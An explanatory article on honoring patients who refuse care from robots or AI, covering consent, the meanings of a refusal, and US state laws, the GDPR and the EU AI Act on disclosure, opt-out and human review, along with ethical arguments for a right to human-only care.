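# Honoring Patients Who Refuse Care from Robots or AI

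## What it means to refuse machine care

Machine care is care, advice, monitoring or documentation that a robot or an AI system provides for a patient. It includes a robot that helps someone out of bed, a synthetic voice that phones before an appointment, and software that writes up the doctor's notes. Patients may refuse it in words or by conduct, such as hanging up or pushing a device away. They are not necessarily refusing the treatment itself. A woman who sends away a robot with a blood pressure cuff may be happy for a nurse to take the reading.

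Hospitals have long dealt with patients who refuse an operation or would rather not have a medical student in the room. Refusing care from a machine resembles both. How staff can respond depends first on the kind of machine.

### What the patient meets

Refusal is easiest to picture with robots that touch or lift people. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, asked 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about four kinds of robot: one that fetches supplies, one that gets patients into bed, one that tracks vital signs and one that helps people move around. If a patient refuses the robot that helps people into bed, it can leave the room and two nurses can do the job. But a robot halfway through a lift must first reach a safe state, in which it can stop without endangering the patient.

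The caregivers generally rated the robots well, particularly for logistics and heavy physical work, but less so for tasks that need close personal contact. These ratings come from staff, and a patient being lifted by a robot may judge it differently from a nurse whose back it spares. Londoño and colleagues also assume that people accept robots task by task. Refusal presumably works the same way, so a patient who rejects the lifting robot has not expressed a view on the robotic cart that brings the linen.

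Companion and pet robots do no medical work, so refusing one stops no treatment and leaves no medical task for someone else to take over. The best known is Paro, a robotic seal pup that moves and makes sounds when stroked, which care homes use largely with people who have dementia. A resident can refuse it by handing it back or turning away, and for residents who have lost much of their speech, turning away may be the only refusal they can give. But if the home brought in the seal because nobody had time to sit with a resident, taking it away leaves her with nothing, and the home probably owes her human company.

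Some AI talks or writes to patients. The Star's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) describes Ana, an AI voice that phones people before a medical appointment to help them prepare and answer their questions, at any hour and in languages from Hindi to Haitian Creole. A patient can refuse Ana by hanging up, but he still needs the instructions. If he has to fast and nobody tells him, he may lose his appointment. The clinic has honored his refusal only when a person has told him what Ana would have. Some patients will want Ana, and for a Haitian Creole speaker whose clinic has no interpreter on a Sunday, Ana may be a much better option.

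AI that records a visit is usually a scribe, an app that listens to the conversation and drafts the clinical note. According to KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?*, clinicians should ask permission first, usually verbally, and patients can have the scribe paused when something sensitive comes up. Patients who decline altogether still see the clinician, who will likely go back to typing. One reason to object, according to Penn LDI's *Penn Nursing Leaders Speak Out on AI's Growing Role in Patient Care*, is that people who know a machine is recording them may say less and trust the system less. Sensors that monitor a room around the clock are harder to refuse than scribes. The AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* mentions machines in long-term care that "watch" for residents who have fallen out of bed. A resident who has one switched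 off loses that protection unless staff look in more often.

The hardest machine care to refuse is decision support that the patient never sees. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, who was taking in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to take her to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. She got a slow infusion instead only after a nearby physician intervened, Euronews (2025) reports. A patient in her position sees a nurse with a drip, with no visible machine to refuse and no way of telling that software prompted the order.

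If she had said on arrival that she wanted no AI in her care, she might have meant that a human should make the decision, which is roughly what the physician's intervention gave her. Or she might have meant that no software should score her at all, which is much harder to arrange. The scoring can run inside the same electronic record that holds her allergies and lab results, and Healthcare Innovation's *ONC* reports that over 99 percent of US non-federal acute care hospitals had a certified record system by 2024. The hospital would need software that lets staff exclude one patient from scoring while keeping her chart. On a human-only pathway, a patient gets the same care but deals only with people, and staff switch off the AI uses she refused. Such a pathway is easy to arrange for a patient who refuses Ana, but for one who refuses a sepsis alert, it depends partly on the hospital's software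 supplier.

### Consent, capacity and who delivers the care

Informed consent is the ordinary procedure by which a patient accepts or declines care. The clinician explains the proposed care, its possible benefits and risks, and the alternatives, including no treatment. The patient then decides, free of pressure. The explanation matters as much when the patient refuses as when they accept, because someone who declines care under a false impression hasn't made much of a choice.

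The procedure assumes that the patient has capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it is made. Capacity can vary by decision and over time, so a diagnosis doesn't settle it. A man with moderate dementia may be unable to weigh heart surgery but able to decide who washes him, and a woman with delirium on Monday may be able to decide for herself by Thursday. An unusual preference, such as refusing a care robot because it seems creepy, isn't a sign of incapacity. To refuse a machine, a patient needs to understand only that a machine would do the task, who would do it otherwise, and what she might lose by waiting for that person. People who can't understand this may still dissent, which means objecting through words or behavior, and their dissent still deserves some weight.

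Consent doctrine developed around refusing treatments, which is different from refusing whoever or whatever delivers them. When a capable patient refuses a drug, staff comply by not giving it. If she wants the drug but refuses the robot that brings it, someone has to bring it instead. That takes staff time, so a hospital may not have enough staff to honor her refusal.

Requests for a different human carer have the same structure as refusals of machine care. Hospitals are wary of some of these requests because staff are scarce and because a patient who rejects a nurse for her race wrongs that nurse. Rejecting a lifting robot wrongs nobody in this way, so the main objection to it is the shortage of staff.

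How clearly a treatment can be separated from whoever or whatever delivers it depends on what one thinks care is. Londoño and colleagues summarize the work of the ethicist van Wynsberghe, who sees care as a relational practice that can't be reduced to a set of tasks. On that view, a wash from a robot is different from a wash from a nurse, and a patient who refuses the robot is turning down an inferior substitute for what she needs. If care is only the tasks, the two washes are the same and she is expressing a preference about staffing, which gives her refusal a very different weight. Surgical robots also make the separation less clear. A surgeon operates them, so a patient who refuses one is mostly choosing another surgical technique, which looks much more like refusing a treatment.

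### Four meanings of one "no"

Suppose a voice like Ana's phones a man about next week's colonoscopy. He says "No, I don't want this" and hangs up. He could be refusing any of four things:

- The machine. He wants the colonoscopy and the instructions, from a person. A nurse should ring him.
- The treatment. He doesn't want the colonoscopy, and a human caller would get the same answer. He needs a talk with a clinician about what he would be forgoing, and then his decision stands.
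- The timing. He is driving. The same system could call again at six and he would be perfectly content.
- The use of his data. He would talk to software, but he doesn't want a company to keep the recording or improve its product with it.

Some ways of misreading a refusal are worse than others. If the clinic mistakes a refusal of the timing for a refusal of the machine, a nurse makes an unnecessary phone call. If it mistakes a refusal of the machine for a refusal of the treatment, it cancels a test the man wanted, and he may not find out until the day of the test. If it mistakes a refusal of the treatment for a refusal of the machine, someone who has already declined a procedure faces a second round of persuasion, this time from a human. Asking "Would you like a person to call you about it?" would resolve most of these cases, if someone asks before the clinic cancels anything.

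Refusals of data use are harder to honor than other refusals, because stopping the conversation may not be enough. KFF Health News reports that companies may use data from an appointment to improve their software without telling the patient, and that they face far fewer restrictions once they have removed identifying information. A patient who asks how a company uses her data may not get a clear answer. She might like the scribe because it lets her doctor look at her, but still object to what happens to the recording afterwards. Switching off the scribe would take away a tool she wants and would not affect recordings from earlier visits.

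### The AI Now report on nursing

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a refusal of this ambiguous kind. The AI Now Institute, a research group sharply critical of the AI industry, published the report in November 2026. The report follows a nurse called Susan through a twelve-hour night shift in which she deals with at least eight kinds of AI. Her least favorite is the "AI nurse", a program on a screen that is supposed to make discharge easier. An older man in Room 400 throws a shoe at it. The electronic board on his wall couldn't parse his accented speech, he didn't understand how to follow up with his specialists, and he wanted to talk to a human.

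Wells and Park state that Susan is fictional and that her day is a composite of real nurses' experiences, so the scene with the shoe can't be cited as a real incident.

The story is still useful as an illustration. The man is refusing only the machine, not his discharge or his specialists, and he is upset because he can't find out how to see those specialists. If ward staff recorded only that a patient threw things, they would miss this. Software that couldn't follow his questions about appointments would probably not have understood "get me a nurse" either, so the fault that provoked his refusal would also have hidden it. Susan's shift also includes a "virtual nurse", apparently a person working remotely, whose name and location she never learns, so a patient who refuses every screen may be refusing a person without knowing it.

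The evidence behind the composite is modest. It comes from eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop of about 60, according to a Chinese news summary, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026). All the participants belonged to National Nurses United. Mills Rodrigo's *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* describes how the union has criticized AI in hospitals earlier and harder than most. Wells and Park acknowledge that a sample this small can't show how common these experiences are, or how they differ between types of hospital. HCA Healthcare, whose scheduling software drew much of the criticism, replied that the opinions of 16 union members don't measure how well the software works.

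The interviews' evidence about patients therefore comes through nurses, and some of it is indirect. Nurses said that the scheduling software had once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. They also described hospitals that introduced AI tools quickly, often without telling nurses what had changed, and said it was unclear who is responsible when a tool goes wrong. Wells and Park conclude that this haphazard and "seemingly covert" rollout carries significant risks for patients as well as workers. The interviews don't measure how many patients object to AI or how many would choose it. But however common refusal turns out to be, a nurse who doesn't know which tools are in use can't tell a patient what they could refuse.

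### What is in use in 2026

The available counts mostly cover software in the United States. ASTP (2025), the federal health technology office, found that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. It defines predictive AI as statistical analysis and machine learning that classifies individuals or gives them a risk score. Generative AI, which writes text, was less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had it in their record systems and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Both sets of figures are old for this technology, and the true numbers are very likely higher now.

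More recently, KFF Health News reported that nearly a third of physician practices use AI scribes. *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, October 2026) reported that 32% of nurses use AI every day, mainly for patient education, communication and administration. This makes the categories a little less clear, because a patient who has asked for a human may get one who reads out an explanation written by software.

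At Duke University's hospitals, a tool has drafted discharge notes about patients' social needs for 13,491 hospitalizations since November 1, 2025, according to the university's health innovation institute, DIHI (2026). Clinicians graded the notes above 4.75 out of 5 on average, and the institute estimates that the tool saves one team 975 hours a year. That is perhaps two or three minutes a patient, so one refusal would add almost no work for the team. If every patient refused, the extra work would amount to about half of a full-time job.

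Hippocratic AI, which sells voice agents for patient calls and hospital wards, claims more than 180 million patient interactions, and Imbryk Gazette's *Hospital chains deploy artificial intelligence to automate nursing labour* (2026) repeats the figure. It is the largest number in circulation and the least trustworthy, because it is the company's own count and one patient may account for many interactions.

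Some uses of AI now come close to prescribing. In Utah, the company Doctronic is piloting AI that helps renew existing prescriptions, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). In April, the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the program, arguing that a renewal requires a new clinical assessment.

On some wards, people disagree even about whether to call a technology AI. In November 2026 a hospital in Springfield, Ohio, was preparing to replace dozens of the technicians who watch patients' heart rhythms. Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, calls the replacement AI, while the hospital's spokesperson called it an upgrade of "patient monitoring technology". A heart patient there who asked whether AI was watching her could get a different answer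 depending on which description her nurse had heard.

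## Checking what the law requires

A patient who refuses machine care usually wants a person to take over, but US law seldom entitles her to one. Most state laws on AI in health care require doctors and hospitals to tell patients about it, but not to give them a choice.

People often confuse four legal duties: to disclose AI, to obtain consent, to let the patient opt out, and to provide a human. Take Ana, the voice agent that phones patients before appointments. If the clinic only has to disclose AI, Ana can introduce itself as software and carry on. If the clinic must obtain consent, Ana has to ask first, and a patient who says nothing hasn't agreed. If the clinic must offer an opt-out, Ana can go ahead but has to stop if the patient objects. Only a duty to provide a human ensures that a patient who refuses to talk to Ana still gets the fasting instructions, and it is the most expensive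 of the four.

All the US measures below are now law, but three (California's AB 1979 and AB 1609, and Colorado's SB 26-189) do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

### What the right to refuse treatment covers

The right to refuse treatment is much older than any law about AI. In the United States, a capable adult can refuse almost any treatment, even one that would save her life, and a clinician who treats her anyway may be liable for battery, or unlawful touching. *Can documenting a resident's refusal of care-giving recommendations...*, an article in the nursing home trade publication McKnight's, calls this right "near absolute".

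The right to refuse treatment is most useful against machines that touch people. A patient who tells staff to take the lifting robot away can rely on it, because she is refusing to be lifted that way. It probably gives her little power to refuse a sepsis score, which involves no physical contact. The right also only lets her stop treatment, so if she refuses the robot and no nurse is free, it doesn't oblige the hospital to find one.

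Federal rules give residents of US nursing homes the right to refuse or discontinue treatment. According to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Federal Bill of Rights Nursing Homes*, they also have a right to know in advance what care the home will provide and "the type of care giver or professional" who will provide it. The drafters presumably had nurses and aides in mind, so whether a robot counts as a type of caregiver is arguable. A home that plans to use one for transfers would still be unwise not to tell residents.

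The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets a resident choose her attending physician, but it doesn't entitle her to treatment that is medically unnecessary or inappropriate. Other clauses let her choose providers of health care services, consistent with her care plan, and require the home to reasonably accommodate her preferences. These clauses are probably her best argument for a human carer, though they don't mention machines. Care planning must also take account of her personal and cultural preferences, so it is worth having "a person, not a robot" written into the plan. If she lacks capacity, a proxy generally exercises these rights for her. England and Wales have their own rules in the Mental Capacity Act.

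### Disclosure in Texas and California

Texas has two disclosure laws that overlap awkwardly. One of them, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, took effect on September 1, 2025. It requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including for recommendations based on a patient's record, to tell their patients about that use and to review any records the AI creates.

The other law, HB 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its text, in the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), requires a provider to disclose the use of AI no later than the day the service begins. In an emergency, the provider may wait but must tell the patient or her representative as soon as reasonably possible. The notice must be clear and in plain language, and the provider may use a hyperlink to direct people to it.

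The Texas Medical Association and the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory read HB 149 differently. The health care clause applies when a provider uses AI "in relation to" a service, but the required notice tells the patient that she is interacting with an AI system. The association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* says the law covers care in which the patient interacts with AI. The firm's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients Related to the Use of AI in Healthcare Services* says it could affect virtually any AI used in care.

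The difference matters for someone like the woman in Nevada whom a hospital's software flagged for sepsis. She never interacted with the software. If the same thing happened in Texas, HB 149 would not require anyone to notify her, on the medical association's reading, although SB 1188 might still require her clinician to mention the alert.

The Texas attorney general enforces HB 149 and must first give the provider 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties start at $10,000 and reach $200,000 for a violation that the provider can't fix. Patients can't sue under the law.

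California's AB 3030 is narrower, applying only when a hospital, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. It took effect on January 1, 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers' AI-Generated Patient Communications*. The text, in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), requires a disclaimer at the top of a letter or email, on screen throughout a chat or video, and at both the start and the end of a phone call. The communication must also explain how to reach a human provider, an employee or another appropriate person.

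Two exceptions let clinics leave out much of what patients might want to know. If a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, the clinic doesn't have to mention AI, so a patient who would object to a letter drafted by software may never find out. The law also exempts administrative matters such as scheduling and billing. It doesn't cover a call from Ana to confirm a time, but it does cover a call about the patient's blood thinner. General instructions to fast are harder to classify.

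AB 3030 requires telling patients how to reach a person, but it does not require providing one. A phone number would apparently be enough, and the law sets no deadline for anyone to answer.

### Consent and opting out

Few US laws require consent to AI, and those that come close mostly concern recording. Vermont's *An act relating to allowing telehealth appointments to be recorded* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) prohibits either side from recording a telemedicine visit unless both agree, so a doctor needs the patient's consent before an AI scribe can record one. The governor signed it on April 20, according to Downs Rachlin Martin (2026). The act covers recordings and doesn't single out AI, so it might not apply to a scribe that transcribes speech without storing the sound. California also requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. A 2025 Illinois law does mention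 AI, and requires a therapist to get the client's written consent before using it to help with a session that the therapist records or transcribes.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), the enacted form of H.814, was signed on May 18. The rights it grants concern neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter brain activity, and include a right to change one's mind about using them. On AI in ordinary care, the act directs a state advisory council to recommend further legislation by January 15, 2027. It contains no duty to disclose AI, obtain consent, offer an opt-out or provide a human.

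None of the state laws described here gives patients a general right to opt out of AI in their care. If a Texas patient reads the notice and objects, neither Texas law requires her doctor to turn the software off. She can look for another doctor, which is much easier in Houston than in a county with one hospital. Otherwise, she depends on her hospital's policy or on a clinician willing to work without the tool.

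### A human who reviews, and a human who answers

Some laws require a person to be involved in a patient's care, though the patient may never meet that person. The clearest case is California's AB 1979, which became law on September 30, 2026. The California Nurses Association sponsored it, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in those functions.

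When software only advises, the law also requires a hospital to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Legislators removed language from one draft that would have required the professional to actually exercise that judgment and forbidden clinical decisions based solely on the software's output. The law therefore helps a nurse who wants to overrule a sepsis alert, but it doesn't stop a nurse with too many patients from following every alert.

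AB 1979's rules on AI in clinical care don't give patients a right to refuse it. AB 1979 also brings companies that offer health care chatbots under California's medical confidentiality law, which restricts selling or sharing medical information for purposes unrelated to care. This may help people who object to the use of their data.

Vermont requires human involvement in mental health services. PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI-only therapy and tightens data broker rules* (2026) reports that Act 156, signed on June 17, prohibits companies from providing these services independently through AI.

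Colorado's SB 26-189 seems to offer more. The governor signed it on May 14, 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026), and it replaces a broader AI law from 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lists health care among the services it covers. If software materially influences a decision that denies or restricts a person's access to one of these services, that person can ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the available evidence and may not simply default to the software's output. The organization has to provide this review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

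Almost no patients at Colorado hospitals will be able to use that right, because the act exempts entities covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from its main duties except in decisions about employment. Those entities include health plans and nearly every provider that bills insurers electronically. The act also exempts medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) describes the remaining duties as more targeted than those in the 2024 law.

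Two of those duties matter to patients. A hospital must give a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, which it can include with its other notices. If it uses software to decide who qualifies for financial assistance, it must also explain the software's role and how to request human review.

The exemption covers health care providers only if they operate from a location in Colorado, so a Coloradan whose telehealth company works entirely from another state may have a stronger right to human review than a patient in a Denver hospital. But the telehealth patient can use that right only after a decision has gone against her, so it doesn't help someone who wants to deal with a person from the start.

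### AB 1609 and the 15-minute rule

AB 1609, also from California, comes closest to creating a right to talk to a person. When Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced it in January, his office named health care among the services for which being unable to reach a human "can have serious consequences" (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). His proposal would have required large companies to connect customers with a live representative within five minutes. The version that became law on September 28 allows 15 minutes and exempts hospitals.

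As enacted, the law in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) covers businesses that provide goods and services to customers and have more than $500 million a year in gross national revenue. It protects people with a California account address. A covered business can't pass off a customer service chatbot as human, and it must give customers a simple way to ask for a person wherever it provides customer service. It can meet the second requirement by recognizing ordinary spoken requests or menu choices.

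Once a customer asks, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect her with a person within 15 minutes or to schedule a specific time within one business day for a person to contact her. Pharmacies that must offer consultations under state rules can instead call her back within one business hour.

Suppose a woman phones a large pharmacy chain at 2 p.m. on a Friday, gets a chatbot and asks for a person. The chain can connect her by 2:15, have a pharmacist ring her within the hour, or offer her an appointment. If the chain is closed at weekends, the appointment can be as late as Monday at 2 p.m. That wait would be fine for a billing error but too long for a question about tonight's dose. Once she is connected, the chain must try to keep each wait under 15 minutes and all her waits together under an hour. These deadlines don't apply if she phones after business hours or sends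 an email.

The duty is also less strict than "15 minutes" suggests. A business meets the good-faith standard by using commercially reasonable and practicable standards designed to achieve compliance, and the law excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and unforeseen circumstances beyond the business's control. Whether the business has hired enough people to answer the phone is a separate question. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A few such penalties would be a minor expense for a company with revenue above $500 million, but they could add up to a large sum if a prosecutor counted every ignored request as a separate violation.

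The hospital exemption seems to cover almost any call a patient would make. The enacted text lists communications about patient care, clinical services, scheduling, intake, referrals, emergency services, prior authorization, discharge planning, follow-up care, billing and insurance, as well as other administrative functions directly related to care. CalMatters' summary says only that the exemption covers communications by a hospital "as specified", which could suggest a narrower exemption.

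The exemption grew as the bill moved through the legislature. Early drafts had none, a later one exempted only nonprofit general acute care hospitals, and the final version exempts all general, psychiatric and special hospitals. There is a reasonable case for some exemption, because having to answer every billing call within 15 minutes might take hospital staff away from more urgent calls. But that argument could have supported a longer deadline or an exemption for emergency departments, and it doesn't obviously justify leaving patients with no right to reach a person about their discharge.

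The law does help some patients. The exemption doesn't mention pharmacies, health insurers, telehealth companies or nursing homes, so the law probably covers those that are big enough. It is less clear whether it covers clinics that belong to a hospital system but hold their own licenses. Where the law does apply, it covers only customer service. A nursing home resident could use it to get past a chatbot in the billing department, but not to insist that a nurse, rather than a robot, wash her.

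### Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, looks much more like a right to refuse. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. An organization can still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. It can base them on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

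Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, so it doesn't apply in most clinics. If software marks a suspicious area on a scan and a radiologist examines the scan before deciding, the decision isn't solely automated, and the patient can't use Article 22 to object. European data protection authorities take the view that a token sign-off doesn't count as review, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A patient will rarely be able to tell whether the review met this standard.

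In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice read Article 22 more broadly. It held that a credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a medical risk score that clinicians nearly always follow might fall under Article 22 even though a doctor signs the order. But the case was about credit, and it is unsettled how far the reasoning extends to hospitals.

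Van Kolfschooten (2024), a legal scholar, takes up that question in *A Health-Conformant Reading of the GDPR's Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decision-Making*. Van Kolfschooten points out that traditional patients' rights don't include a right against automated medical decisions, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't add one. Van Kolfschooten therefore proposes interpreting Article 22 for the medical setting in a way that gives patients firmer protection. This is attractive because patients can already refuse a treatment that software recommends, but they may also care how their doctors arrived at it. The main difficulty is deciding how much influence from software is too much. If every score that doctors usually follow needed explicit consent, hospitals would have to ask patients about dozens of tools, some of which protect them by catching what tired staff miss.

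Van Kolfschooten also argues for a right to human contact. This would cover situations that Article 22 doesn't, such as a robot washing a resident, which involves no significant decision about her. Both rights are still proposals, so a patient can't yet rely on either in a dispute with a hospital.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly regulates the companies that build AI and the organizations that use it. Developers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A human must be able to oversee, override and stop any system the act classes as high-risk. This class includes systems that triage emergency patients and many AI medical devices. The oversight requirement lets a clinician stop such a system but doesn't oblige them to do so when a patient asks.

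The act's duties to individual patients are less consistent. An organization must tell people when it uses certain listed high-risk systems to help make decisions about them, and people can request an explanation if such a decision significantly affects them. Emergency triage is on the list, but medical devices in general are not. Under these provisions, a hospital might therefore have to tell a patient that software had ranked her in the emergency queue, but not that software had read her scan.

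The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were originally due in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software, now uses December 2027 in its advice to insurers. A software vendor's advice is weak evidence of a legal deadline, so a hospital should confirm both dates in the EU's Official Journal. Disabled patients may have further claims under the UN disability convention, which the EU has joined.

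### Common situations

| Situation | Duty | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A capable US patient objects as a robot is about to lift her | Staff must respect her refusal and not use the robot on her | No general duty to find a nurse to lift her |
| A US nursing home plans to use a robot for personal care | Tell the resident in advance what type of caregiver will provide it, and consider her preferences | The rules don't mention robots or promise a human |
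| A California clinic's AI voice discusses a patient's health with her | Disclose the AI at the start and end of the call, and explain how to reach a person | No deadline for that person to answer |
| A Texas doctor uses AI to help with a diagnosis | Disclose it | No right to have the doctor switch it off |
| A Vermont doctor wants an AI scribe to record a telemedicine visit | Obtain the patient's consent | Covers recording, not other uses of AI |
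| A Californian asks a large pharmacy chain's chatbot for a person (from January 2027) | Make a good-faith effort to connect her in 15 minutes, book a contact within one business day, or call back within one business hour | Business hours only, and she can't sue |
| A Californian asks her hospital's phone agent for a person | None under AB 1609; under AB 3030, instructions for reaching someone if the call is clinical | No right to reach a person within any set time |
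| A Colorado hospital uses software to decide who gets financial assistance (from January 2027) | Explain the software's role and how to request human review | No matching duty for clinical decisions |
| A doctor in the EU properly reviews an AI's reading of a scan | Article 22 doesn't apply; human oversight duties will apply if the AI is high-risk | No right to refuse the AI; van Kolfschooten's right is only a proposal |

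## Deciding how far a refusal must be honored

The law seldom settles what a hospital owes a patient who refuses care from robots or AI, so the hospital has to decide much of it on ethical grounds. Most of the ethical debate is about AI that helps doctors diagnose illness and plan treatment. Refusing this kind of AI could also harm the patient most, because the software may be better at diagnosis than her doctor.

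### Three arguments for a right to refuse

In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) return to their earlier proposal for a patient's right to insist that physicians alone diagnose her and plan her treatment. The right wouldn't cover all equipment that contains AI. A patient could accept a scanner that uses AI to sharpen its images and still insist that a radiologist interpret them.

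Defenders of such a right offer three grounds for it. One is that physicians not only diagnose patients but also help them work out what they want. Many patients arrive without a settled view on whether, say, they would accept months of nausea for a somewhat better chance of survival. They form a view by talking to a physician, who then helps them act on it. If software picks the treatment, the patient may never work out what she wanted. Relatedly, Ploug and Holm regard explaining a diagnosis as a moral act, in which the physician has to judge how much the patient can take in, what she wants to know and how she is vulnerable.

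This is a good argument for giving the patient a physician to talk to, but a weaker one for making that physician work without software, since a doctor can take a list of options from a program and discuss them at length. Ploug and Holm also expected AI to outperform physicians at some diagnoses long before it could explain them sensitively. Chatbots can now adapt an explanation to a frightened patient fairly well, so the argument depends more on whether she wants to hear from someone accountable for the decision.

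Patients are most likely to justify a refusal by citing bias and opacity. The software may be less accurate for people like the patient, and because nobody can fully trace how it reached its output, neither she nor her doctor can check it in her case. Ploug and Holm cite the well-known example of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Removing its racial bias would have raised the proportion of Black patients in the program from 17.7% to 46.5%.

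Doctors are biased too, and they can't always say how they reached a conclusion. Ploug and Holm answer that a doctor can at least give reasons and reconsider. Even so, the argument rests on a comparison, so it supports refusing when the software is worse for this patient than her doctor would be, or when nobody knows which is worse. A hospital that has tested its software on patients like her, and can show her good results, has mostly answered the argument.

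The last ground is political. A patient may fear that AI will leave a generation of doctors unable to diagnose without it, and may not want to contribute to that. Her refusal alone will have almost no effect on the future of medicine, but the same is true of a single vote, and people don't usually think that makes voting pointless. Ploug and Holm now regard this political ground as the best justification for a right to physician-only diagnosis, provided that the patient's concerns are rational and satisfy public reason. In political philosophy, public reason means reasons that citizens can offer one another without relying on a particular religion or worldview.

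### Whether the patient needs a good reason

That condition causes a problem when two patients refuse the same diagnostic software for different reasons. One worries that doctors will lose their skills, and the other believes that a thing without a soul should not judge the sick. The first patient meets the condition and the second probably does not, although both want the same thing and honoring either refusal would burden the hospital equally.

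To apply the test, hospital staff would have to assess each patient's ideology or religion. They don't do this elsewhere in medicine. For example, they accept a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion without asking her to defend her theology. It seems better to base the right on individual autonomy and on social pluralism, the idea that people with very different convictions have to be able to use the same hospitals.

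If patients don't need good reasons to refuse care from robots or AI, anyone can refuse it, so the right needs other limits. Three are plausible: a physician shouldn't have to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, honoring the refusal shouldn't cost too much, and it shouldn't deprive other patients of adequate care.

The limit about harm must be applied carefully, because patients may refuse treatment even when refusing will harm them. It applies more naturally when the patient wants the physician to do something, such as operate based on a diagnosis the physician thinks is unsafe without the software. Calling a cost "too high" is also vague until someone says what else the money would have paid for. The limit about other patients is the clearest, since a hospital can identify the people who would wait longer.

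In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) say that the strength of a patient's objection to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, may depend on the interest behind it. They give more weight to worries about privacy, human oversight, past discrimination or a model that nobody has tested on people like the patient than to a bare wish to forbid a technology.

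A clinician should ask why a patient objects, because the answer often shows what would satisfy her. If she is worried about an outside company getting her data, for example, she may accept a tool that runs on the hospital's own computers. But she doesn't have to justify her refusal, and it still stands if she won't give a reason.

### Stopping a machine and supplying a person

Refusing AI and asking for a human instead are different demands, though a patient may make both at once. Holm's (2024) lecture slides list refusing AI and receiving "human only" care as a single right. Temsah and colleagues treat refusing AI as a negative claim, which only requires the hospital to refrain from something and can carry a lot of weight. In their view, a patient who also wants a parallel human service is making a positive claim on staff, time and infrastructure, which is harder to justify.

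The argument, roughly, is that people have strong claims over what others do to their bodies and with their health information, and that refraining from such things usually burdens others little. Providing a person instead, however, takes staff time that other patients also need. So the hospital must nearly always stop using the robot or AI when a patient refuses it, but it needn't always provide a human equivalent.

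The premises seem right, but the conclusion can leave a patient with very little. If a care home lifts everyone by robot and has no staff to spare, a resident's only alternative to the robot is to stay in bed. Temsah and colleagues also say that refusal should not lead to "denial or reduction of otherwise appropriate care". That aim is not fully compatible with the conclusion, because where a machine is the only way to get some care, a patient who refuses it loses that care unless the hospital supplies a person.

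Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues instead that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists. Yu is right about care that people can't do without, but the claim seems too strong to apply to every refusal. A woman who sends away a robot because she can't bear it near her benefits even if nobody replaces it.

It also matters how the shortage came about. A hospital that never had enough nurses can honestly tell a patient that nobody is free, but one that bought robots and then cut the nurses who did the lifting has a weaker excuse, because it caused the shortage. Hospitals should therefore work out how many staff they need to cover refusals before they cut any.

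### The comparison with a trainee surgeon

Temsah and colleagues suggest comparing a refusal of AI assistance with a patient's objection to a trainee taking part in an operation, to a surgeon running overlapping operations, or to one team member standing in for another. In these cases the patient wants the operation but has an interest in who performs it and who is responsible. They don't think refusing AI assistance closely resembles refusing a test or a drug.

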